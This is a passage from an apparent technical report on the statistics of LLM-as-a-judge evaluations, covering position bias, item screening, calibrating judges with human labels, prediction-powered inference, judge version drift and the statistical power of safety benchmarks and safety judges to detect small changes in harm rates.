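The median of 53 published gains in win rate was 7.0 points. With one judge, 37 of these gains (70%) fell below the threshold for the benchmark's full number of items, and with two judges, 27 did. On either full benchmark, 80% power with one judge requires a true difference of about 14 points.

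Judging by the variance figures, these failures are due mainly to the judge's preferences. Anand instead attributes them to the number of items, saying that 7 points is a small effect to look for with a few hundred. But with one judge and unlimited items, the threshold would fall only from 9.8 points to 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points. A second judge would therefore help far more than another thousand items. These estimates come from only eleven systems and four judges, and like the pointwise thresholds, they are probably too pessimistic for two versions of one model.

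Pairwise judging also depends more on the judge's ability. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues got their best result from GPT-4o by asking which answer was better (90.5%, against 88.0% for separate scores). With Llama 3.1 8B, separate scores did better (79.3% against 74.2%).

### Position bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In Anand's experiment, the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If models A and B were equally good and A's answer always came first, A would win about 54.3% of the time and B about 45.7%.

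Comparing every system with one baseline in a fixed order doesn't solve this. An equal advantage for all systems would cancel when two of them are compared, but the advantage varied between systems with an SD of 7.3 points and reached 25 at most. Taken at face value, that would shift the gap between two systems by about 5 points in a typical case. (Some of the variation must be chance, with so few items.)

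Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the two results corrects for order bias. If A wins in one order and B in the other, the item counts as a tie. Using both orders doubles the number of judge calls without adding items, but with a fixed order the bias remains no matter how many items are added.

### Choosing items that separate models

The other way to widen the gap between models is to drop the items on which every model does equally well. Anand wrote 71 prompts meant to force differences, such as questions with a false premise or several constraints that interact. Five systems answered them, GPT-4.1 scored the answers twice, and Anand kept the 38 prompts on which the variance between systems was at least 1.0. The main study used 30 of these.

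The variance between systems was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench (0.456 against 0.044). The noise also grew, because prompts that separate systems strongly tend to produce different rankings from one another.

| Item set | Smallest significant difference, one judge and 30 items | The same in SDs between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| Screened prompts | 1.24 | 1.77 |
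| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 2.67 |

The screened set has the worst threshold of the four in points, but the second best relative to the differences it has to detect. Arena-Hard, whose items Anand had not screened, has the best relative threshold. Another benefit of screening was that the correlation between answer length and score was practically zero on the screened prompts, which set explicit limits on format and length. On the public sets, longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.21 to 0.25).

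Screening can easily produce a false gap between models. If the firm drops the two letters on which models A and B tied, B's lead rises from 0.33 to 0.50, but so does the standard error, so the evidence is as weak as before. Screening improves a test only if the chosen items also separate models on new answers and the firm then collects more items of that kind.

Selecting items based on trial results can also favour or penalise the models used in the trial. Suppose A and B are each right on 70% of all items, and the firm keeps only those that A got wrong in a trial. On the same answers, A now scores zero, while B may still score well. Collecting new answers from A would remove the effect of bad luck, but A would still be at a disadvantage on items that are hard for it in particular. Selecting items on which several models' scores differ widely is fairer, because a model can be unusually good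 on a selected item as well as unusually bad. This can still bias the test if most of the screening models come from one family, since the selected items may mainly separate that family from other models.

The judge used for screening, GPT-4.1, poses a similar risk, which Anand checked. GPT-4.1 was not a judge in the main study, but other OpenAI models were. If the prompts separated systems only because they suited GPT-4.1, the share of variance due to systems should have risen most with those OpenAI judges. Instead, it rose to 3.8 times its MT-Bench value with Anthropic's judges and 3.2 times with OpenAI's. Anand also split the systems randomly into halves and ranked the prompts by how well they separated each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.757, compared with 0.597 for MT-Bench, so prompts that separated one half usually separated the other.

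However, both halves contained old and new models. Among the ten current frontier models, the advantage over MT-Bench disappeared, and differences between systems accounted for 1.9% of the variance. Prompts that a weak model fails may be easy for every strong one. A test meant for frontier models should therefore be screened on models of about that strength, preferably not the ones it will later compare.

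Even then, the screened items no longer represent ordinary use. If B leads by half a point on letters chosen for difficulty, its lead on a normal week's letters could be a tenth of that, too small to justify switching. The firm would need a random sample of letters to find out.

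## Can human labels correct judge scores, and at what cost?

The firm could also pay people to score some of the letters and use their scores to correct the judge's. A few dozen human labels are enough to correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall. Correcting a comparison between two models takes many more, because the judge may make different errors on each model's answers.

### Subtracting an offset or fitting a curve

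The simplest *calibration* shifts every judge score by the same amount. If people give 50 replies an average of 3.6 and the judge gives the same replies an average of 4.4, the firm subtracts 0.8 from every judge score. A linear calibration also corrects the spread. It subtracts the judge's average from each judge score, multiplies the result by the ratio of the human standard deviation (SD) to the judge's, and adds the human average. *Equipercentile* mapping is nonlinear and replaces each judge score with the human score of the same rank, so the judge's median becomes the human median.

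Sunkavalli tried all three on the Brazilian practice essays, which twelve judges had scored from 0 to 1,000. The typical error (root mean square) on 400 essays not used for calibration, averaged over the judges, was:

| Correction | Labelled essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile curve | 100 | 178 |

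Using 30 human-labeled essays improves the result by 29 points, compared with 31 points for 100 essays. The curve did worse than the offset because it also fitted noise in the small sample. The straight line's small advantage could be due to chance.

Most of the remaining error is disagreement about individual essays, which subtracting an offset can't remove. How much a judge improves therefore depends on the size of its offset. The squared error is the squared offset plus the remaining squared error, so removing the offset would cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error from 243 points to about 153, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 183 to about 181. The harshest judge would then be more accurate than the most lenient one. A large raw error is therefore a poor reason to reject a judge if human labels are available to correct its scores.

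Calibrated scores can still be too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. An offset estimated from 100 labelled essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of essays still got the wrong result. An offset also works less well when a judge scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low, as in two of Sunkavalli's four groups of American essays.

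Adding the same offset to both models' scores doesn't change the difference between them. Correcting both with a shared curve can't restore distinctions lost at the judge's ceiling. In the earlier example of models C and D, the judge gives its top score to every answer worth a 4 or a 5. A curve fitted to answers from both models converts every top score to the same number, about 4.53, so the gap stays at zero. Fitting a separate curve for each model converts C's top scores to 4.47 and D's to 4.59, which recovers the true gap of 0.10. But that gap comes from people telling 4s from 5s, and its precision depends on how many answers they labelled.

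### When the judge changes

A calibration is valid only for the judge version on which it was made. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same essays:

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
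| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If the firm scored model A with Sonnet 4.5 last year and model B with Sonnet 4.6 this year, the change of judge alone would put B 133 points behind. Calibrating each version on 100 labelled essays removed this false decline on average, with an error of up to 13 points either way in 95% of cases.

Detecting a change requires no human labels. The firm keeps a fixed set of answers, has the new version score them again, and applies a paired test to the two sets of scores. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays gave at least 86% power to detect four of the five changes. The fifth change, of 19 points, was too small to detect reliably with 20 essays. The differences between versions had SDs of 47 to 104 points, and even with an SD of 47, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is about 29 points. With 100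 essays, the power to detect the 19-point change was 99%.

Watching for a drop in agreement with human scores works less well. For the 133-point change, this method had 77% power with 20 essays, and it doesn't show the direction or size of the change. The firm should also store the old scores, because it may lose access to the old judge. Sunkavalli's provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

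### Correcting a yes/no judge

For a judge that passes or fails answers, the correction follows from the earlier formula for the share it passes. With *p* for that share, *θ* for the true share of good answers and *J* for sensitivity + specificity − 1,

*p* = (1 − specificity) + *θJ*, so *θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1)/*J*.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 replies. People label another 200 replies and find 100 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 90 of the good ones and rejects 70 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9, its specificity is 0.7 and *J* is 0.6. The corrected share of good replies is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%.

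The interval has to cover the uncertainty in all three measured quantities. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected share as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁]/*J*²,

where *n* is the number of judged replies and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good ones. (For small samples, the paper adds a few imaginary successes and failures, much as the Wilson interval does.) In the example:

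| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | 60% | ±3.0 |
| Corrected, if the error rates were known exactly | 50% | ±5.1 |
| Corrected, with error rates from 200 labels | 50% | ±10.3 |
| The 200 human labels alone, if randomly chosen | 50% | ±6.9 |

The raw interval is the narrowest, but the corrected estimate falls far outside it. In the paper's simulations with this judge, 1,000 answers and 200 labels, raw intervals almost never contained the true share, while corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

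In the last row, the firm would do better to discard the judge's verdicts and use the human labels alone. Even with unlimited verdicts, the corrected margin would be ±8.9 points. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, the paper's formula implies that both must be above about 85% before the correction can beat the same labels used alone. At 90%, the correction is better when between 17% and 83% of answers are good, and at 95%, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval.

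For ratings from 1 to 5, a five-by-five table replaces the two rates. For each score an answer can deserve, the table lists how often the judge gives each of the five scores, and the correction inverts this table. A ceiling on the judge's scores can make the inversion impossible. If the judge's scores are distributed the same way for answers worth a 4 as for answers worth a 5, the table's entries for those two groups are identical and the correction has no unique solution.

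### When the judge is more accurate on one model

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every model saves labels, but it can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. Suppose 70% of model A's answers and 75% of model B's are good. The judge has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity on A's answers, and 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity on B's. It passes 78.5% of A's answers and 71.3% of B's, so A appears seven points ahead even though B is better. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A divides the gap by A's *J* of 0.55, which widens A's false lead to 13 points.

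Fiedler found this happening with real answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers. Mistral Large, for instance, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen and only 0.09 on Gemma. The estimates of Gemma's lead, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
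|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| A separate correction for each | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

The shared correction made the wrong estimate larger, and its intervals still excluded zero. Separate corrections removed the false certainty, but their intervals were too wide to be useful.

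Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and checking whether the two values clearly differ. In biology, this check would have clearly revealed the problem. It is less reliable when the models are nearly equal. On mathematics questions, where the true gap was 0.3 points, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero for both judges, but the shared correction still produced significant gaps of 8.9 and 5.7 points in Qwen's favour. The check also requires labels for both models, which removes most of the saving that sharing a correction was meant to provide.

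### High agreement is no protection

High agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge doesn't favour one model, yet researchers often report it and then run their statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a yes/no judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of a model's answers can still score the model five points too high or too low. Two equally good models could therefore appear ten points apart.

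Arawjo simulated comparisons in which nothing differed except the judge's bias. With ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because random noise lowers agreement but also hides the bias, so as noise shrinks, agreement rises and the test detects the bias more easily. With pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time. When Arawjo gave the judge no bias, the rate stayed at 5%, but researchers can't tell from an agreement figure whether their judge is biased.

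Arawjo also shows the problem in real scores. Six older judges rated 860 student essays on four topics, and their averaged scores agreed with trained raters at a kappa of 0.66. A test on the judges' raw averages found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The trained raters' scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Although the judges came from six companies, they overrated one topic by 0.15 points on average and underrated another by 0.06.

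### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects each comparison with labels from that comparison and includes the uncertainty of the correction in the interval. Suppose the firm has 1,000 letters answered by both models:

1. The judge scores both replies to every letter.
2. The firm draws 100 letters at random, and people score both replies to each.
3. On these 100 letters, B leads by 0.23 according to people and by 0.08 according to the judge. The judge therefore understates B's lead by 0.15.
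4. On the other 900 letters, the judge puts B ahead by 0.10. Adding 0.15 gives a corrected lead of 0.25.
5. The variance of this estimate is the variance of the judge's differences divided by 900, plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by 100.

If the human differences have an SD of 1.0, the judge's have an SD of 0.8, and the two correlate at 0.7, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40. The 100 human labels alone would give 0.03 to 0.43. Adding 0.15 to all the judge's scores and testing them as usual would give an interval only 0.10 wide, because this method ignores the uncertainty in the 0.15.

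With a poor judge, the errors can vary more than the human scores do, and the result is then worse than using the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

estimate = human average on labelled items + *λ* × (judge average on unlabelled items − judge average on labelled items).

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The judge contributes an estimate of how far the labelled letters differ from the rest. Leniency cancels out in the formula's bracket, and *λ* adjusts for compression. In the earlier yes/no example, PPI++ would give a margin of ±5.7 points, compared with ±6.9 for the labels alone and ±10.3 for the correction from sensitivity and specificity.

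PPI can also reveal a difference that the judge's scores miss. In Arawjo's simulated example, a new prompt makes feedback better but shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. On 60 items, the judge's raw scores put the new prompt 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. When people scored 15 of those items, PPI estimated that the new prompt was 1.43 points ahead (0.53 to 2.32), close to the true difference of 1.5.

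On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead with both judges, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 and 13.7 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, outside the first estimate's interval (5.9 to 23.7). When *J* is low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so an unlucky sample of labelled questions may explain why both estimates were too high.

### How many labels a judge replaces

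The value of a judge in PPI++ depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. With *n* labelled items out of *N*, the result is about as precise as one from

*n*/(1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels. For 100 labels, this gives:

| *ρ*² | Worth with 1,000 items in total | Worth with unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 labels | 125 labels |
| 0.4 | 156 labels | 167 labels |
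| 0.6 | 217 labels | 250 labels |
| 0.8 | 357 labels | 500 labels |

Arawjo's simulations gave similar multipliers, about 1.5 at a *ρ*² of 0.4 and 2.3 at 0.6. Arawjo suggests aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and giving up on a judge below 0.2. Sunkavalli's essay judges have a *ρ*² between 0.22 and 0.31, so they would multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1.3 to 1.5. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the human and judge score differences on each item. A judge whose scores reflect how hard each letter is, but don't distinguish between the two replies, will have a high correlation for scores and a low one for differences.

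Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. At the prices quoted earlier, a human evaluation costs about $1 and a thousand judge evaluations cost $10 to $50. With a *ρ*² of 0.4, the judge replaces 56 labels in the table's example, so the firm would save $6 to $46. If an oncologist charges $500 an hour and labels ten answers an hour, those 56 labels would cost $2,800.

A judge with a severe ceiling can still reduce the number of human labels needed. With human scores alone, detecting the gap between models C and D takes about 1,246 labeled answers per model. If the judge scores poorer answers correctly and fails only to distinguish 4s from 5s, PPI with unlimited judge scores would need about 330 human labels per model. The judge scores account for the variation that comes from poor answers, and the human labels separate the 4s from the 5s.

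Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per model and sets 15 as the minimum. When labels are that scarce, restricting the judge's error rates to plausible values can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, but keeps those error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error fell by up to 9%, or by up to 30% when the method also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. Reducing variance by 9% or 30% through labeling alone would take about 10% or 43% more labels.

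### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a yes/no judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This holds for any unbiased method and any number of verdicts.

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdict is also right on 900, the judge makes 100 errors, as many as there are wrong answers. In the best case, it flags all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, so half its flags are false. Its squared correlation with the truth is 0.44, which makes the human labels as informative as 1.8 times as many labels without the judge. This multiplier approaches its limit of 2 as the model's and the judge's accuracy rise together toward 100%. In the worst case, the judge adds no information even if it agrees with people on 90% of answers, because a judge that passed every answer would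 agree just as often.

The theorem depends on how the judge's accuracy compares with the model's, so it applies where judging is about as hard as answering. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, especially against a reference. The limit rises as the judge improves, from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the judge answered each question itself and marked a model correct if it gave the same answer. The savings in human labels stayed below a factor of two, and were often far smaller, except when strong judges marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also stayed below two with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but for models close to the judge's level it raised the factor above two only once, and only slightly. All these models are from 2024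 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to newer ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model. It matters most for a new frontier model, which may be better at the task than any available judge.

### Modelling the judge

Two other approaches model the judge's behaviour statistically. Both assume that a continuous quality score lies behind each rating, and that *cutpoints* divide this score into the categories 1 to 5. The cutpoints can be unevenly spaced, so the steps between ratings need not be equal.

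Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, treat people and LLM judges as graders in one analysis:

hidden score = average + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect.

The grader effect measures leniency, and the grader-by-model effect is the system-by-judge interaction discussed earlier. Other terms can account for the item or the length of the answer. The analysis is Bayesian and gives an uncertainty range for every term. It can also explain poor agreement between graders. In one simulated example, agreement was below zero, but removing each grader's overall severity raised it substantially because the graders had mostly disagreed about the level of the scores.

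Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, aim to predict what a person would say about each answer. Their method, Bridge, assumes that

judge's hidden score = *β* × human hidden score + *γ* × features of the answer,

where the features might be its length, formatting or tone. It calculates the judge's hidden score from the probabilities of its possible ratings, then uses a few human labels to estimate *β*, *γ* and the human cutpoints. With six judges on two benchmarks, the adjusted scores matched human ratings better than the raw ones. Each *γ* also comes with a significance test, so an evaluator can check whether the judge rewards length more than people do.

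*Skewed Score* is better for finding out which graders favour which models, and Bridge is better for improving individual scores. PPI's main advantage over both is that its correction stays valid however the judge errs. Bridge can adjust only for the features its user includes. In the simplest version of *Skewed Score*, which has no grader-by-model term, a judge's favouritism counts as evidence about the models, and thousands of judge scores outweigh a few human ones. An evaluator could also combine approaches by improving a judge's scores with Bridge and then using them in PPI, as long as each step has its own human labels.

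### When the labels are not a random sample of the truth

PPI requires the labelled items to be chosen at random. If people label only the letters that led to complaints, the judge's errors on those letters may not resemble its errors on the rest. The same problem arises when a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the human labels, because its errors on the labelled items are then unusually small. Arawjo advises tuning the judge on separate data, even if tuning only means reading a few disagreements and rewording the prompt.

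The correction from sensitivity and specificity still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled and unlabelled sets, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 50% of a model's answers are good. If 75% of the labelled answers are good, this correction still gives an average estimate of 50%, while basic PPI gives 60%. Letters that led to complaints would probably not meet the condition of equal error rates either, since they are likely to be harder to judge.

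The effect of label errors depends on whether they are random. If raters score some replies too high and others too low by chance, PPI still gives the right average, but with a wider interval. For a fixed number of ratings, having each rater score different replies is then better than having two raters score the same ones, although some double scoring is needed to measure how much raters disagree.

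Consistent mistakes in the human labels carry over into the corrected score. Suppose 80% of replies are good and the judge is perfect, but the raters mislabel 10% of the good replies and 10% of the bad ones. The judge then appears to have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 69%, and the correction changes its accurate 80% to 74%, the share of replies the raters would label good. If the raters prefer one model's style, the correction will add that preference to the judge's scores.

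Some disagreements between raters have no right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria often allow several reasonable readings, but evaluators usually merge people's ratings into one "gold" label. One rater may find a brief reply to an angry customer efficient while another finds it curt. If the firm records only the majority view, a judge that agrees with the minority counts as wrong, so its measured error rates depend on how the firm settled the disagreement. A clearer rubric would help more here than additional labels.

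## Can a judged safety test detect a small change between model versions?

Most public safety tests are too small to detect a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Developers are often looking for changes of about this size, because current models rarely produce harmful outputs and each version usually differs little from the last. A judge's errors can multiply the number of prompts needed, and small differences in its errors between versions can hide a real change or make it appear to go the other way.

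### Why rare harms need so many prompts

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The 1% is an assumption about frontier models, because published harm rates are scarce. Four of the suites show the range:

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
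| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model with the usual two-sided test, or about 3,679 with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The percentages in the table match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would lower SafetyBench's power to about 47%. The calculations for the suites differ only in the number of prompts. They don't account for the fact that XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure whether a model refuses too much, or that SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the table shows what tests of these sizes can detect and doesn't compare the suites' quality.

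A small change is hard to detect because so few outputs are harmful. On 520 prompts, the older model would produce about five harmful outputs and the newer one about three. With counts that small, the newer model would match or exceed the older one's count more than a fifth of the time. On 4,670 prompts, the expected counts are 47 and 23. Changes in more common harms are much easier to detect. Four of the eight suites have enough power to detect a fall in the rate of harmful outputs from 8% to 4%.

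Pairing can reduce the number of prompts needed if both versions fail on the same ones. If the older version fails on every prompt that the newer one fails on, about 1,600 prompts are enough. If their failures are unrelated, pairing gives almost no reduction.

The randomness in models' answers limits this overlap. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got a different label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) in at least one of the 20 runs. At a temperature of 1.0, changing only the seed changed the label on 13% to 24% of prompts. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable for Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen examined in most detail. Larger models may be more stable.

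Larsen recommends sampling each prompt several times and treats the most common label as the truth, which works poorly for rare harms. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in 20 would count as safe, yet someone who sent it 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The harm rate across all answers includes these rare harmful answers, and a single answer per prompt estimates it without bias.

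Many safety prompts are also variants of a few templates, so each adds less information than an independent prompt would. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within templates, a test is only as informative as one with 29% as many independent prompts. The number of prompts required therefore rises from 4,670 to about 15,900.

### Bounding one model's harm rate

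Showing that one model's harm rate is below some limit takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. The limit is 0.57% with no harmful outputs in 520 prompts and 0.14% with none in 2,100.

A model with a harm rate of 1% would produce at least one harmful output in 299 prompts 95% of the time, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, reaching the same 95% chance takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has, and a model would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time.

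These limits apply only when a model produces no harmful outputs, which rarely happens if its true rate is near the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no harmful outputs on 520 prompts only about 7% of the time. If it produced three harmful outputs, the upper limit would be about 1.5%. A suite of this size can therefore show that a harm rate is below 1% only when the rate is far below that.

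If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, zero flags in 520 prompts imply an upper limit of 1.15% on the rate of harmful responses, rather than 0.57%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 messages from real users. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the two benchmarks represent real attacks.

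### What judge errors do to a rare harm

Suppose 1% of the older version's answers and 0.5% of the newer version's are harmful. For each of four judges, the table shows the expected number of answers flagged out of 10,000 from each version, and the number of prompts needed for 80% power.

| Judge | Flags, older version | Flags, newer version | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 50 | 4,670 |
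| Misses half the harms, no false flags | 50 | 25 | 9,370 |
| Catches 90% of harms, wrongly flags 2% of safe answers | 288 | 244 | 21,000 |
| Catches every harm, wrongly flags 2% of safe answers | 298 | 249 | 17,400 |

The lenient judge in the second row misses many harms, but every flag it raises is correct. The judge in the third row catches almost twice as many harms, yet it needs more than twice as many prompts to detect the same change. Nearly all answers are safe, so a 2% error rate on them produces about 200 false flags per version. These flags add random variation without helping to show which version is safer. The earlier shrinkage factor *J* wrongly ranks the third-row judge above the lenient one (0.88 against 0.5) because it does not account for how much the flags vary.

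Making a judge harsher therefore doesn't solve the problem. A judge told to flag anything doubtful will catch more harms, but it will probably also wrongly flag more safe answers. Even if the judge never misses a harm, the test needs 17,400 prompts if it wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. A judge that catches 90% of harms does better than the lenient one only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.5% of safe answers.

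False flags can also reverse the result. Suppose the newer version writes longer warnings that mention dangerous details, and the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of its safe answers instead of 2%. The newer version then gets 294 flags and the older one 288, although the newer one gives half as many harmful answers.

Having people check every flag is a better remedy. With the judge in the third row, the test would then need about 5,190 prompts per model, and people would have to review about 280 flagged answers in total. This would not reveal the harms the judge missed, so the comparison would still be biased if the judge missed more of them in one version's answers. Checking for that would require people to review many unflagged answers, because only about one in 970 of the older version's unflagged answers is harmful.

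### How accurate safety judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on the outputs of four open-weight models attacked with five methods, and collected human labels for 6,642 of those outputs. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only about 51% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold for flagging an output would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, one judge's scores ranked a harmful output above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

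These accuracy figures describe very hard cases. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so that judge had misclassified every harmless output in the data. The data included few ordinary refusals, which judges usually recognise. The four judges were also specialised safety classifiers, some built on models as old as Llama 2, so current frontier models may do better.

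The share of flags that were correct is more relevant to rare harms. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text appears to attach its percentages to the wrong groups.) Even a reasonably accurate judge can have a share this low. In the worked example, the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and only 18% of its flags on the newer version's answers and 31% on the older version's are correct.

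Accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. On harmful requests with no attack applied, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Two versions of one model probably differ less than Llama and Gemma do, but a small change between them can be detected reliably only if the judge's error rates are nearly the same for both.

### How stable their verdicts are

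A safety judge's verdict can also change when the answer stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written safety policy and transcripts of AI agents at work, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They measured how often verdicts changed between identical reruns, after rewordings that three people agreed kept the policy's meaning, and after a switch from a strict policy to a lenient one.

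| Judge | Identical reruns | Reworded policy, above reruns | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |

Restructuring the policy's sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts beyond rerun noise, the largest effect of any single rewording. For Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini, moving the policy's exceptions to the front had the largest effect, up to 9.1% for DeepSeek. Real changes in strictness moved at least three times as many verdicts as the worst rewording, almost all from unsafe to safe. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic policy changes with comparable strength. Rewording changed GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts no more often than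 rerunning did, so those changes may be ordinary noise, though Weng and colleagues call the model "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear-cut cases under an equivalent policy.

The direction of the changes matters more to a comparison than their number, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. Some cosmetic edits shift verdicts mostly in one direction. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as a version number and a review date to the policy, GPT-5.4 mini changed 16 of 200 verdicts to unsafe and 5 to safe. The share of unsafe verdicts rose by 5.5 percentage points, eleven times the half-point change in the worked example. The transcripts included many unsafe and ambiguous cases, so the effect on mostly safe transcripts would probably be smaller.

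A developer would need a very large sample to rule out such an effect. For a judge that changes 5% of its verdicts on reruns, Weng and colleagues calculate that detecting 5 extra points of change takes 185 transcripts, and detecting 3 extra points takes 477. By the same formula, detecting half a point takes about 15,300. It is far easier to keep the policy text and the judge fixed and use them to score both versions' transcripts, as with the essay judges whose severity changed between releases. A wording effect then cancels out if it is the same for both versions.

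### Developers' own comparisons

Anthropic compares its models with an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model talks to the model being tested in simulated scenarios, where the investigator can play the user, invent tool results and restart conversations. A separate judge then scores the session. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, the audit puts each model through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and covers roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

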